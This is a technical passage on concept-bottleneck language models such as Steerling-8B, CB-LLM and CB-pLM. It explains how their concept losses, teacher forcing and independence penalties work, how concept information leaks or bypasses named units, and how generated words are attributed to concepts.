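Suppose the labelling model tags 70% of the chunks about beekeeping and misses the rest at random. Steerling's concept loss treats every missing label as a zero, so the loss is lowest when Steerling gives a chunk about beekeeping a probability of about 0.7 instead of 1. The "beekeeping" unit still responds to the right texts, but more weakly than it should.

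Errors that follow a pattern are worse because they change what the unit detects. If the labelling model labels hobbyist guides as "beekeeping" but misses reports on commercial honey farms, the unit named "beekeeping" learns to detect only amateur beekeeping. False labels can instead make the unit broader than its name, for example if recipes that mention honey often get the label.

Madsen and colleagues treated missing labels as unknown when they trained the labelling model. CB-pLM's training does the same by leaving missing values out of the loss, but Steerling's own training treats a missing label as a sign that the concept is absent. This matters because the labelling model can assign only a limited number of concepts to each chunk, and many concepts overlap. If a chunk fits both "beekeeping" and "honey production" but gets only the first label, it becomes a negative example for the second.

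The human study of Atlas would probably not have revealed the shift towards amateur beekeeping. The typical words, such as "hive", "nectar" and "swarm", would come from chunks that already had the label, and a rater would reasonably accept "beekeeping" as their name. A better test would check whether the trained unit responds to new texts about commercial honey farms.

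## Training the concepts together with text prediction

The named units in a generator's concept layer have to learn to match their labels while the output layer learns to predict text. These goals conflict whenever a unit could improve a prediction by not matching its label.

Suppose a news generator is training on a business story that contains the sentence "The company missed its sales goal", and the concept "sport" has a positive weight for the token "goal". A higher activation for "sport" would make the model more likely to predict "goal" correctly, so training on text prediction alone would raise that activation even though the story is not about sport. Preventing this requires a second loss that compares the activation with the label.

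### CB-LLM: two losses and a penalty

For CB-LLM, Sun and colleagues minimise the sum

concept loss + token loss + λ × *R*(*W*)

together with two terms that push concept information out of the unnamed units. The token loss is the usual negative log-probability of the next token. *R*(*W*) is a penalty on the weights between named concepts and tokens.

The concept loss is a cross-entropy. It turns the activations of the named units into probabilities, as the output layer does with logits, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability for the correct label. Suppose "sport" has an activation of 4, "world" has 1, and "business" and "technology" have 0. "Sport" then gets a probability of 0.92. If the label is "sport", the loss is 0.08. If the label is "business", the loss is 4.1, and training lowers the activation of "sport" and raises that of "business".

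Each term has a gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would change that term. The gradient of the concept loss updates the concept layer and the transformer beneath it. The gradient of the token loss updates those and the unnamed units and output layer. The gradient of the penalty updates only the concept-to-token weights.

The conflict therefore arises in the concept layer and the transformer, where both losses act. The token loss raises a concept's activation if the concept's weight for the correct token is higher than its average weight across all tokens, with each token weighted by its current probability. If "sport" has a weight of 0.5 for "goal" and an average weight of 0.1, the token loss pushes its activation up with a strength of 0.4. The label "business" pushes it down, but this push weakens as the probability of "sport" falls, so the activation can settle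 slightly above the level that the label alone would produce.

The concept loss also does not constrain the overall level of the four activations. It depends only on the differences between them, so raising all four by 2 does not change it. Training could use this level to store information that helps predict tokens but that none of the four names describes. This possibility follows from the form of the loss and is not a measured fault of CB-LLM.

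The penalty is an elastic net, which combines the absolute values and the squares of the weights *w*:

*R*(*W*) = α × Σ|*w*| + (1 − α) × ½ Σ*w*²

Sun and colleagues set α to 0.99 and λ to 0.0007 in their classifiers, so the absolute-value term dominates the penalty. This term pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is, so a weight survives only if it improves the predictions enough to balance that force. The squared term pulls in proportion to a weight's size, 200 times harder on a weight of 2 than on a weight of 0.01, so on its own it would leave thousands of small weights in place.

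The penalty leaves most of the weights for "sport" at or near zero, so the list of words the concept affects is short enough to read. But the unnamed units have no such penalty, so predicting "goal" through them adds less to the training loss. Sun and colleagues warn that the output layer may rely too heavily on the unnamed units anyway, and the penalty probably strengthens that tendency.

### CB-pLM: true values throughout training

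Ismail and colleagues use a similar sum for proteins:

token loss + α × concept loss + β × orthogonality loss

The orthogonality loss discourages overlap between the named and unnamed vectors. The token loss covers the 25% of amino acids in each sequence that training masks. The concept loss is a squared error for every concept, whether a database annotation or a calculated quantity. If a protein's scaled molecular weight is 0.6 and the model predicts 0.5, the squared error is 0.01.

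They deal with the conflict by separating the two tasks. Throughout training, the output layer receives the true concept values instead of the predicted ones, which Koh and colleagues called independent training. Because the output layer does not use the predicted values, the token loss cannot distort them directly, but it still trains the shared transformer through the unnamed vector.

Ismail and colleagues say that training the output layer on true concept values makes leakage impossible. It does stop the layer from learning to use information hidden in the predicted values. But when the finished model runs without true values, the output layer has to use predictions containing errors that were absent from its training. The x-ray classifier trained this way was slightly less accurate when nobody corrected its concept predictions.

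### Steerling: at least one token in the chunk

Because Steerling's labels apply to whole chunks of text, Madsen and colleagues combine a concept's activations within a chunk into a single probability that the concept appears at one or more tokens. If a concept has activations *k*₁ to *k*ₙ at the masked tokens of a chunk, then

chunk probability = 1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)…(1 − *k*ₙ)

The formula treats the activations as independent probabilities. With three masked tokens and activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the probability that the concept appears at none of them is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216, so the chunk probability is 1 − 0.216 = 0.784. The concept loss is −ln(0.784), or about 0.24, if the chunk has the label, and −ln(0.216), or about 1.53, if it does not.

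The chunk probability can be high because one token has a high activation or because many tokens have low ones. With 150 masked tokens that each have an activation of 0.01, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 0.78. The loss is almost the same as in the first example, although no word stands out. A low concept loss therefore does not show that a unit responds specifically to the words that express its concept.

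The gradient does favour tokens that already have higher activations. For a chunk with the label, the push on each token's score before the sigmoid is proportional to the token's current activation. In the first example, the token at 0.7 is pushed seven times as hard as the token at 0.1. Training therefore tends to widen existing differences between tokens, but 150 equal activations all get the same push.

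When a chunk lacks a concept's label, every activation of that concept must be extremely small. A chunk probability of 1% over 150 masked tokens allows an average activation of only about 0.00007. Any given chunk lacks labels for nearly all of the 33,732 concepts, so most of the concept loss consists of comparisons like this.

This makes the reported average hard to interpret. Steerling's concept loss on new text is 0.002. If each chunk has about eight labels, as in the sample of predicted labels that Mistral rated, a program that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have an average loss of about 0.0022. Because Steerling's figure is rounded to 0.002, we cannot tell how much better it does than such a program.

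The rule counts only masked tokens because those are the positions the model has to predict. If "hive" is visible and "the" is masked, the "beekeeping" unit can match the label by activating at "the", since the hidden state there also reflects the surrounding words. An activation may therefore mean that the concept fits the passage, rather than that the token itself expresses it.

### Training the unnamed units on what is left

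The unnamed units have no labels, so they need another target. Madsen and colleagues subtract the embeddings of the chunk's labelled concepts from the hidden state, and train the unnamed part to match what remains:

target for the unnamed part = *h* − (sum of the labelled concepts' embeddings)

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the unnamed part and this target, averaged over the masked positions. For example, with two entries per vector, if the hidden state is (3, 1) and the only label is "sport", whose embedding is (2, 0), the target is (1, 1). If the unnamed units produce (0.8, 1.1), the loss is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

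The residual may still be needed even if the unnamed units match their target perfectly. Suppose they produce (1, 1), but the model activates "sport" at 0.8 instead of 1. The named part is then (1.6, 0) instead of (2, 0), and the residual has to supply the missing (0.4, 0). The residual makes up for errors in the named activations as well as for anything the unnamed units miss.

The reconstruction loss updates only the unnamed units. If it also updated the transformer, training could reduce the loss by making the hidden states simpler instead of improving the units. Steerling's full objective adds this loss to the token loss, the concept loss and an independence loss that discourages overlap between the named and unnamed parts. All four losses have a weight of 1.

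### Replacing predictions with true concepts

Early in training, the concept activations are close to meaningless, so Madsen and colleagues protect the output layer from them with teacher forcing, a partial version of independent training. With a set probability, the program replaces the predicted named part with the sum of the labelled concepts' embeddings. It also replaces the unnamed part with its reconstruction target, with a separate probability. The table shows how they changed the two probabilities.

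| Stage | Chance of using the true named part | Chance of using the target for the unnamed part |
|---|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | 1 | 1 |
| End of pretraining | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Start of mid-training | 0.5 | 0 |
| End of mid-training | 0 | 0 |

At the start of training, the program always makes both replacements. The labelled embeddings and the target add up to exactly *h*, so the output layer learns as it would in an ordinary language model. The concept units train at the same time.

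Keeping both probabilities at 1 would leave the model unprepared for use, when no labels are available. Madsen and colleagues give this as their reason for lowering them. They tested the schedule in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, lowering the probability for the named part early in pretraining and then holding it at either 0.5 or 0. The test did not include keeping this probability at 1.

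To measure the effect on the concept embeddings, they took a sample of concepts, found the tokens whose logits each concept's embedding raises most, and had Mistral rate from 1 to 5 how well those tokens matched the concept's name. The average rating rose to about 3.7 when the probability was held at 0.5, but leveled off near 2.6 when it was 0. Text prediction was about equally accurate in both runs, so ordinary benchmarks alone would not have revealed the difference.

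The likely explanation is that the embeddings learn only from the token loss during pretraining, since the concept loss trains the activations and the reconstruction loss does not update the embeddings either. The embedding of "beekeeping" therefore has to learn to raise the logit for "hive" from the chunks where it is added to the sum. Chunks that really have the label tend to contain words like "hive", but if the embedding is added wherever an unreliable unit is active, it is also trained on many unrelated words.

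Teacher forcing affects the output mainly when parts of the residual are deleted, which makes the output layer depend on the concepts. It has little effect when the residual is intact, because *h̄* then equals *h* whether the named part is true or predicted. The deletion rate was 0.3 in the small model but 0.1 in Steerling-8B's pretraining, so teacher forcing may have helped the large model less.

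Madsen and colleagues also introduced teacher forcing to reduce leakage, which occurs when the token loss makes an activation carry information beyond its label. The ratings of 3.7 and 2.6 are for the words that an embedding promotes. Leakage concerns what makes the unit active, so comparing these ratings does not test whether teacher forcing reduces it.

The same choice between 0.5 and 0 mattered much less for the unnamed part. At 0.5, the small model predicted text slightly better and had higher accuracy on HellaSwag, but the concept layer accounted for slightly less of the logits than at 0.

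In mid-training, the team lowered the probability of using the true concepts in the named part from 0.5 to 0 so that the model would learn to work entirely from its own predictions. The embeddings kept what they had learned, with an average rating of 3.73 before mid-training and 3.77 afterwards. The data, the deletion rate and several other settings changed at the same time, but the ratings of the team's smaller models also stayed almost the same through a final phase in which the probability fell to 0. Removing the true concepts seems to damage the embeddings if it is done early but not if it is done late.

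In the last third of the 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining, as the replacements became rarer, the overlap between the named and unnamed parts rose sharply. Madsen and colleagues attribute this problem to the reduced use of true concepts together with a schedule that masked more and more of the text. Their explanation fits the timing, but both changed over the same period, so the run cannot show how much each contributed.

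### Training from scratch or converting a finished model

Steerling-8B and CB-pLM were trained with concept losses from the start, while CB-LLM adds them to an already trained model. Madsen and colleagues argue that starting early is better, because pretraining forms a model's internal representations and fine-tuning can only rearrange them. Ismail and colleagues also present building from scratch as an advantage, because it lets designers plan for control and interpretability from the start.

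Both teams give this as a reason for their design, not as an experimental result. Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without a concept layer, and Ismail and colleagues compared different ways of giving a protein model its concepts. But both teams trained all these models from scratch, so the comparisons don't test conversion.

The practical case for converting a finished model is strong. Pretraining Steerling-8B took 320 graphics processors about 21 days. Sun and colleagues instead started from Llama-3-8B and used at most 100,000 texts from each of their three largest datasets. Training CB-LLM took roughly as long as fine-tuning Llama-3-8B without a concept layer, and its concept units were nearly as accurate as the ordinary fine-tuned classifier described earlier. These results are good evidence that a finished model can acquire two to 14 broad concepts, but they do not show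 that the method would work for 33,732 concepts.

Conversion can also work without any labelled examples. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, inserted a layer of 100 concepts into a small finished model that turns sentences into vectors. They proceeded as follows:

1. They selected the concepts automatically from Wikipedia's category graph, favouring those whose scores varied most across a sample of texts.
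2. They ran a description of each concept through the model's lower layers, which gave one vector per concept.
3. For a new text, the layer computes a similarity score between the hidden state and each concept vector. It then rebuilds a hidden state from the 100 scores alone and passes it to the upper layers.
4. They retrained the upper layers to reproduce the original model's internal vectors. They kept the lower layers frozen, because changing them would have made the concept vectors out of date.

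Training the general-purpose version took 15 passes through the training text at about 22 minutes each, or five and a half hours on one graphics processor. With a new classifier trained on its output, it labelled AG News stories with 91.78% accuracy, compared with 91.63% for the original model. On Yelp reviews it scored 90.44%, compared with 90.78% for the original. Despite their similar accuracy, the two models gave different answers for about 6% of the Yelp reviews.

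These results are for classification. The new layer reduced the original hidden state from 384 entries to 100 scores, with no unnamed units beside them, so a generator with this layer would have the same problem as in the example of the two sports sentences. Each score's link to its name comes from the lower layers' encoding of a short description, and training includes no concept loss to check the scores against labelled texts.

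A fair comparison would train two copies of the same untrained transformer, one with Steerling's concept layer from the start and the other with the layer added only after ordinary pretraining. Both would train on the same total amount of text, including a long final stage with concept labels. The teacher-forcing experiment comes closest to this, since it shows that early training can affect how well a model's embeddings match their names. But in the run where the true concepts were removed early, they were never restored, so it cannot show whether supplying them later would have worked just as well.

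## Keeping concept information out of the unnamed channel

The token loss rewards a correct prediction regardless of which units produce it. If a news generator's unnamed units also encode that a text is about sport, they can raise the logits for "goal" and "referee", and the model hardly needs the unit named "sport". This is called bypass because information about the concept reaches the output without going through the concept's own unit.

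Suppose the logit for "goal" should be 3.0 higher in sports reports than elsewhere. In one model, the "sport" unit supplies 2.8 of this and the unnamed units supply 0.2. In another, the shares are reversed. Both models predict text equally well, but setting "sport" to zero divides the odds of "goal" by about 16 in the first and by only 1.2 in the second. The second model's explanations are also misleading, because they list "sport" as a minor contributor to "goal" even though the topic was the main reason for the word.

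### Bypass and leakage

Unlike bypass, which weakens the effect of changing a concept, leakage adds unintended effects because a named unit carries information that its name does not describe. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. Its contribution to each logit is still exact, but a user who turns it up may get more men in the text as well as more sport.

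Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how easily leakage arises. They trained two units to recognise handwritten 4s and 5s, but used a set of images that contained neither digit. They then froze the units and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the units' outputs. Both correct outputs were "no" for every image, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. Each output was a probability that depended on how much the image looked like a 4 or a 5, so it carried some information about which digit the image showed. The units were frozen before the odd-or-even training began, so leakage can occur even when the second task's loss does not affect them.

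Terms vary between papers. For instance, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) counts information in a side channel as leakage too.

Unnamed units may reduce leakage because they can carry extra information that would otherwise pass through the named units. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes an earlier proposal along these lines, which attributed leakage to bottlenecks too small for the information they have to carry. Mahinpei and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data in which the label depended on three independent yes-or-no facts. A model with units for only two of the facts still predicted the label almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A network given the true values of those two facts scored 0.875, so the model's two named units must have carried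 information about the third.

Adding an unnamed unit did not fix the leakage. The unit did not consistently encode the missing fact, and in some runs it encoded the named facts instead, which gave the model a way to bypass the named concepts.

### CB-LLM: training against a classifier

Sun and colleagues try to remove concept information from CB-LLM's unnamed units with adversarial training, in which two parts of a system train towards opposite goals. They attach a linear classifier to the unnamed units and train it to identify the text's concept. At the same time, they train the unnamed units to make the classifier's answer as uncertain as possible. If the classifier gives the concepts probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the two losses are

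detection loss = −ln *p*(correct concept)

negative entropy = Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The detection loss updates only the classifier. The negative entropy updates the unnamed units and the transformer beneath them.

Suppose the classifier reads the unnamed units for a sports report and gives "sport" a probability of 0.97 and the other three topics 0.01 each. The detection loss is then 0.03 and the negative entropy is −0.17. If all four probabilities are 0.25, the detection loss rises to 1.39 and the negative entropy falls to −1.39. The classifier is trained to minimise the detection loss, which favours the first outcome, while the unnamed units are trained to minimise the negative entropy, which favours the second. The target is a uniform prediction rather than a wrong one because if the classifier consistently mistook sports reports for "business", the units would still carry information about the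 topic.

The unnamed units can still help predict the next word without encoding the topic. After "The team celebrated its", they could raise the scores of "victory" and "merger" equally, because both fit the grammar, while the "sport" and "business" units determine which word scores higher. Sun and colleagues discard the classifier after training.

They also trained CB-LLM without this step and compared steerability scores, the share of steered texts that an outside classifier assigns to the intended class.

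| Dataset | Classes | Chance | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| AG News | 4 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.76 |

The chance values hold even if a generator produces mostly one class, as long as it writes the same number of texts for each target. A news model that always wrote about sport, whatever the intervention, would succeed exactly when the target was sport and score 0.25.

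Sun and colleagues describe the version without adversarial training as "close to the random generation", which is fair only for SST2, where the score of 0.57 could even be luck if they generated only about 100 texts. The score was 0.69 on Yelp, where chance is 0.50, and it was twice the chance level on AG News and three times on DBpedia. If we rescale the scores so that chance is 0 and perfect control is 1, the results without adversarial training are 0.14 on SST2, 0.38 on Yelp, 0.36 on AG News and 0.15 on DBpedia. With it they are 0.64, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.74. Adversarial training therefore multiplied the control that the named units already had by between two and five.

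The named units' accuracy at recognising concepts differed by less than half a percentage point between the two versions on every dataset. A unit can therefore detect its concept almost perfectly while having little influence on the text, so high concept accuracy is no evidence that information isn't bypassing the named units.

Two things may make the improvement look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The test texts began from an empty prompt, so at first there was no topic for the unnamed units to continue. Turning a half-written business story towards sport would be harder if those units still carried some information about business. The classifier also trained alongside the units, so training only had to make the concept undetectable to the classifier's current version. A new classifier trained on the finished units might still detect the concept, and would test for remaining information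 more directly than steerability does.

### From right angles to zero covariance

Earlier concept-bottleneck generators used an orthogonality loss based on cosine similarity, which is lowest when the named and unnamed vectors are at right angles. Vectors at right angles can still carry the same information. Suppose "sport" has an activation of *a*, the named vector is (*a*, 0) and the unnamed vector is (0, *a*). These are always at right angles, but the unnamed vector contains a copy of the activation. The output layer receives both vectors, so it can still use the copy after a user sets the named activation to zero.

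In *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing*, Andersson, Ismail and colleagues (2026) replaced this loss with a penalty on cross-covariance, which measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together across many examples. Their model predicts how a cell's gene activity would change under a different condition, such as a drug treatment. They chose covariance because, unlike cosine similarity, it doesn't require the named and unnamed vectors to have the same number of entries. The new penalty also detects the copy in the example above, since both entries rise and fall with *a*.

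Madsen and colleagues use a version of this penalty as Steerling's independence loss. They collect the named part *k̂* and the unnamed part *û* at every masked position in a batch of training text, and subtract the average of each entry. Writing Φ and Ψ for the resulting tables, with one row per position, the loss is

independence loss = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (*d*²(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of masked positions, *d* is the length of the vectors (4,096), and ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ΨᵀΦ. Each entry of ΨᵀΦ measures how one entry of the named part and one entry of the unnamed part vary together across positions. Suppose an entry of the named part is 0, 0, 2 and 2 over four positions, and an entry of the unnamed part is 1, 1, 3 and 3. After we subtract each entry's average, both become −1, −1, 1 and 1. The products at each position add up to 4, which the loss penalises. If the unnamed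 entry is 1, 3, 1 and 3 instead, the products cancel and this pair adds no penalty.

The loss updates only the unnamed units. If it also updated the named units, training could reduce the loss by making their activations smaller or more uniform, which would weaken the concepts.

Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because each logit is a linear function of the named and unnamed parts. If every covariance is zero, the two parts' contributions to any token's logit are uncorrelated across positions. This helps avoid counting the same information twice in an explanation, but it doesn't guarantee that the unnamed units contain no information about sport.

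In text, even this weaker property may be undesirable. Andersson and colleagues assume that the unlabelled factors behind a cell are independent of the labelled ones. The equivalent assumption is unrealistic for language, where topic correlates with tense, vocabulary, length and much else. If most match reports in the training text are about men, an unnamed unit for masculine pronouns will be active more often when "sport" is active. The independence loss penalises this correlation even though the unit is not a copy of "sport".

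Training could remove the predictable part of the pronoun information from the unnamed units. The model would still need that information to predict "he" in match reports, and the "sport" embedding could supply it by raising the logit for "he". The loss would then reduce bypass by creating leakage. CB-LLM's adversarial training creates a similar incentive because it penalizes anything in the unnamed units that helps identify the topic. Neither method checks what else a named unit has learned, so neither can detect or prevent this leakage.

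### The residual as another route

In Steerling, information can also bypass the named concepts through the residual. The random deletions that Madsen and colleagues apply during training make a prediction less reliable when it depends on the residual, so the token loss favours putting the information into the concept layer.

The team measures the result by the share of each logit that comes from the concept layer. They add the sizes of the named and unnamed contributions, then divide by the same sum with the residual included. After mid-training, which raised the deletion rate from 0.1 to 0.3, the average share rose from 0.851 to 0.876.

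This share does not show whether the named concepts matter. In the earlier example for "draw", the residual contributed 0.3 of the 4.0, so the concept layer's share was 0.925. If the 2.0 from "sport" moved to the unnamed units, the share would still be 0.925, but changing "sport" would no longer have any effect. Deleting parts of the residual discourages information from bypassing the named concepts through the residual, but not through the unnamed units.

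The original independence loss also stopped covering the residual in mid-training. During pretraining, the program sometimes replaced the unnamed part with everything the true concepts left over, so the loss applied to all of it. In mid-training, the unnamed units always supplied their own prediction, and the loss covered only that prediction. Madsen and colleagues therefore used two terms, each with half the original weight, one for the covariance between the unnamed and named parts and one for the covariance between the residual and the named part.

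Suppose the hidden state shifts by 3 in some direction whenever "sport" is fully active, but the "sport" embedding accounts for only 2. The remaining 1 still rises and falls with "sport". Under the original loss, it could move from the unnamed part to the residual without penalty. The new loss penalises it in either place, so the embedding must account for the full shift to avoid the penalty entirely.

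### Entanglement over Steerling's training

The late rise in overlap during Steerling-8B's pretraining, described earlier, pushed the independence loss to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues suspect two causes. The masking schedule was raising the average share of masked tokens from 20% to 80%, which left the model less context, and the reduced use of true concepts was making the output layer depend more on predicted ones. Their smaller trial runs had not shown this rise.

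The table gives the values after each stage of training, together with the concept layer's share of the logits.

| After | Independence loss | Concept layer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.907 | 0.851 |
| Mid-training | 1.546 | 0.876 |
| Instruction tuning | 2.863 | 0.893 |

Mid-training offers some evidence about the causes of entanglement. It returned to masking half of the tokens on average and phased out the true concepts completely. The loss fell by 19%, but it should have risen further if using fewer true concepts were enough to cause entanglement. The heavy masking may therefore have been the cause, or the two-term loss may have made up for the missing true concepts. We cannot separate these explanations because mid-training also changed the data, the deletion rate and the number of active units.

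Instruction tuning, which trains the model to answer requests, reversed the improvement. The paper's table shows that the measured overlap rose by 85%, although the text calls the change a decrease while interpreting it as greater overlap. The team kept the same interpretability losses and deletion rate as in mid-training, so these were not enough to keep the parts separate on new kinds of data. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, where a reply can differ greatly from the request before it. The measured overlap and the concept layer's share of the logits were both highest at this stage, which is another reason not to treat a high share as evidence against bypass.

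The size of these values is hard to interpret because the formula gives a larger result when the vectors are longer or, for the same covariance, when there are more masked positions. If the team's checks during pretraining followed the masking schedule, the larger number of masked positions could explain part of the late rise.

It is also unclear whether a loss of 1.55 is good for a model of this size, because two predictions based on smaller models disagree. In those models the loss fell as training compute increased. Extrapolating that trend predicted 2.16, so Madsen and colleagues present 1.55 as better than expected. A second fit, which treated model size and amount of text separately and matched the small models more closely, predicted 0.62. By that standard, Steerling-8B is much more entangled than expected.

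### What linear methods miss

CB-LLM's classifier and Steerling's covariance penalty detect only linear relationships, so an unnamed unit can pass both and still carry the concept. Suppose a unit is always 0 in texts that are not about sport, and is +1 or −1 equally often in texts that are. Its average is 0 in both cases, so it has no covariance with "sport", and a linear classifier cannot use it to recognise the topic.

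The output layer can still use this unit to promote sports words. If the unit's weight is 3 for "goal" and −3 for "referee", a value of +1 multiplies the odds of "goal" by about 20, and a value of −1 does the same for "referee". Sports reports will then contain both words more often, even with the "sport" unit switched off. The bypass works because converting logits to probabilities is nonlinear.

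Mahinpei and colleagues found similar hidden information in an image classifier whose training had removed the correlations between its concept representations. They could still predict each of three concepts from any of the representations, including those assigned to other concepts.

In *When Covariance Is Not Enough*, Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test for generators, using the single-cell model of Andersson and colleagues. The task was to change the "tissue" concept of a simulated cell to the ileum, part of the small intestine, while the unnamed units preserved what was particular to the donor. In the first of two datasets they created, moving to the ileum shifted gene activity by the same amount for every donor. In the second, it tripled the strength of each donor's individual pattern, and these patterns averaged to zero across donors. The second dataset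 resembles the unit that takes values of +1 and −1, since the tissue affects the spread of the values but not their average.

The test used 20 donors who were not in the model's training data. The score compares the edited cells with the donor's real ileum cells. A score below 1 means the edited cells were closer to the real ones than a pooled sample of other donors' ileum cells was. The columns show results for three penalty strengths.

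| Dataset and penalty | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shift for all donors, covariance | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Changed spread, covariance | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Changed spread, kernel | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Changed spread, both | 0.15 | 0.21 | 2.16 |

The covariance penalty worked well for the shift but failed at every strength for the changed spread. The edited cells moved towards a generic ileum cell rather than the donor's own. A kernel penalty fixed this. It measures how similar pairs of cells are in their concept values and in their unnamed values, and penalises any relationship between the two similarities. Its similarity measure is nonlinear, so it can detect differences in spread.

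The combined penalty was best at low strengths, but at a strength of 5 it produced large edits that did not resemble real cells. The right strength also depended on the data. For real cells from patients with inflammatory bowel disease, the combined penalty worked at a strength of 10, with a score of 0.41, compared with 0.96 for covariance alone.

These results are for gene activity, and language may contain more or fewer relationships of this kind. But they show that a generator can satisfy a covariance penalty while its edits fail, so Steerling's unnamed units could still contain concept information even if its independence loss reached zero.

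### Training the output layer to use the concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga questions whether the unnamed channel needs cleaning at all, as long as the model responds when someone corrects a concept. The proposed method adds a second task loss, calculated with the true concept values instead of the predicted ones. When the true values are available, the simplest solution is for the output layer to use them and get the remaining information from the unnamed units.

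The main demonstration was a bird classifier with 22 named attributes and 500 unnamed units. Correcting its attributes improved its predictions only when it was trained with the extra loss. With that loss, it identified 73.3% of birds before any correction, compared with 47.6% for a model with only the 22 attributes. Its output weights also looked more like those of the attributes-only model. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most important units, compared with 2.0 without the extra loss.

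CB-pLM already trains its output layer on true concept values, so it should have much of this benefit. In Steerling, substituting true concepts has a similar effect only when parts of the residual are missing. CB-LLM always trains on predicted values. The method might help it less than it helped the bird classifier, because CB-LLM's units already identify a text's topic correctly in nearly every case, leaving little for the true values to add.

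Steering is also harder than correction. In the bird experiments, a correction replaces a wrong value with the true one, which agrees with the image and with whatever the unnamed units have taken from it. But a user who switches a review from positive to negative halfway through sets a value that contradicts the text so far. Training with true values never includes this conflict, so the output layer isn't trained to favor the named concept when the unnamed units disagree with it. It therefore still helps here if the unnamed units carry as little information about the concept as possible.

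## Explaining a generated word by its concepts

For each concept, a user can see its activation and its contribution to a particular token's logit. The contribution can be large even when the activation is small.

Suppose Steerling-8B is about to write "draw". "Formal tone" has an activation of 0.9, but the dot product of its embedding and the list for "draw" is only 0.1, so it contributes 0.09 to the word's logit. "Tournaments" has an activation of only 0.2 but a dot product of 5, so it contributes 1.0. A user can see what the passage is about from the activations, but needs the contributions to see why "draw" scored as it did.

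### Which concepts are active

Sun and colleagues found that CB-LLM's most active concept unit matched the text's class for 96.38% of texts in SST2, 98.55% in Yelp, 94.39% in AG News and 99.24% in DBpedia. Each figure was within one percentage point of the fine-tuned classifier's.

A user can also follow an activation from word to word. In the "zero complaints" example, the reading turns positive at "complaints", a negative word on its own. The unit seems to respond to the whole phrase, although this is only one example.

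CB-LLM writes from left to right, so the activation at "complaints" affects the score of the next word. If the model had written the phrase itself, the activations at "zero", where the sentiment was still neutral, would help explain "complaints". In Steerling, however, the activations at a masked position affect the token that fills that position.

Steerling has far more concepts to tell apart. Guide Labs reports that Steerling detects its named concepts with an AUC of 96.2% on new text. The AUC is the probability that a text labeled with a concept scores higher for that concept than a text without the label, so random scores would give 50%.

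This is a good result for such a long list, but it is weak evidence of the quality of an explanation. If the same figure holds when we compare concepts within one chunk of text, a labelled concept outranks 96.2% of the unlabelled ones on average, which still leaves about 1,280 above it. Steerling uses only its top 32 named concepts at each position. The average of 1,280 could come mostly from a few labelled concepts with very low ranks, and some of the unlabelled concepts ranked above the labelled ones may also fit the text. The share of labelled concepts that reach the top 32 would be more informative.

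### Adding up contributions over a passage

Madsen and colleagues report contributions for a whole chunk of generated text, because the training labels also apply to chunks. For named concept *i*, they calculate

chunk contribution = Σₜ *k*ᵢ(*t*) (*K*ᵢ · *w*(*y*ₜ))

where *t* runs over the positions in the chunk and *y*ₜ is the token that the model wrote at position *t*. If "sport" adds 0.6 to the logit for "match", 0.1 to the logit for "ended" and 2.0 to the logit for "draw", its contribution to these three words is 2.7.

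The sum can rank a concept with a small effect on every token above one with a large effect on a few. In a passage of 100 tokens, "formal tone" might add 0.1 to every token, for a total of 10. If "sport" adds 2.0 to each of three tokens and nothing to the rest, its total is 6. "Formal tone" would rank above "sport" in the explanation, even though no single token depended on it much. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel, so a concept that counted strongly for one token and strongly against another might not appear in the list. Looking at the contributions to a particular word is a safer way to explain it.

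### How much of a logit comes from named concepts

A list of the largest contributions can look convincing even if it accounts for only a small part of the logit. The concept layer's share does not rule this out, because it includes unnamed units as well as named concepts. For "draw", the layer's share was 92.5%, but the named concepts alone supplied 2.5 of the logit of 4.0, or 62.5%.

Steerling-8B's averages of 0.851, 0.876 and 0.893 after its three stages of training also include the unnamed units, as does the figure of "over 84%" in Guide Labs' release announcement. Madsen and colleagues do not report the named units separately, so an average of 0.876 could mean named concepts supply most of each logit or very little of it. The split should be easy to publish because the calculation already requires both totals before adding them, and it would be more informative about the quality of Steerling's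 explanations than the combined figure.

The closest published evidence is the trial on a small model in which a compact form of the unnamed embeddings lowered the share from about 0.90 to 0.80. The change affected only the unnamed units, so before the change they probably supplied at least a tenth of the logits and may have supplied far more.

Even a separate figure for the named concepts would need care, because it depends on whether we explain a word's logit or the gap between two words. The named concepts raised the logits of "draw" and "whistle" equally, so they added nothing to the gap of 2.2 between them. Their share is therefore 62.5% of the logit but zero of the gap, while the concept layer's share is 91% in both cases.

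A unit could add 3 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary, which would increase the concept layer's share without changing any probability. Comparing the chosen word with its most likely alternatives would avoid this problem, and a program could compute that comparison from the same contributions.

### Whether a concept promotes fitting words

A contribution helps a reader only if the concept's name fits its effect. Madsen and colleagues test this with the alignment score, Mistral's 1-to-5 rating of how well a concept's name matches the tokens the concept promotes most. For a concept about academic publishers, these tokens might include "Wiley", "ISBN" and "paperback".

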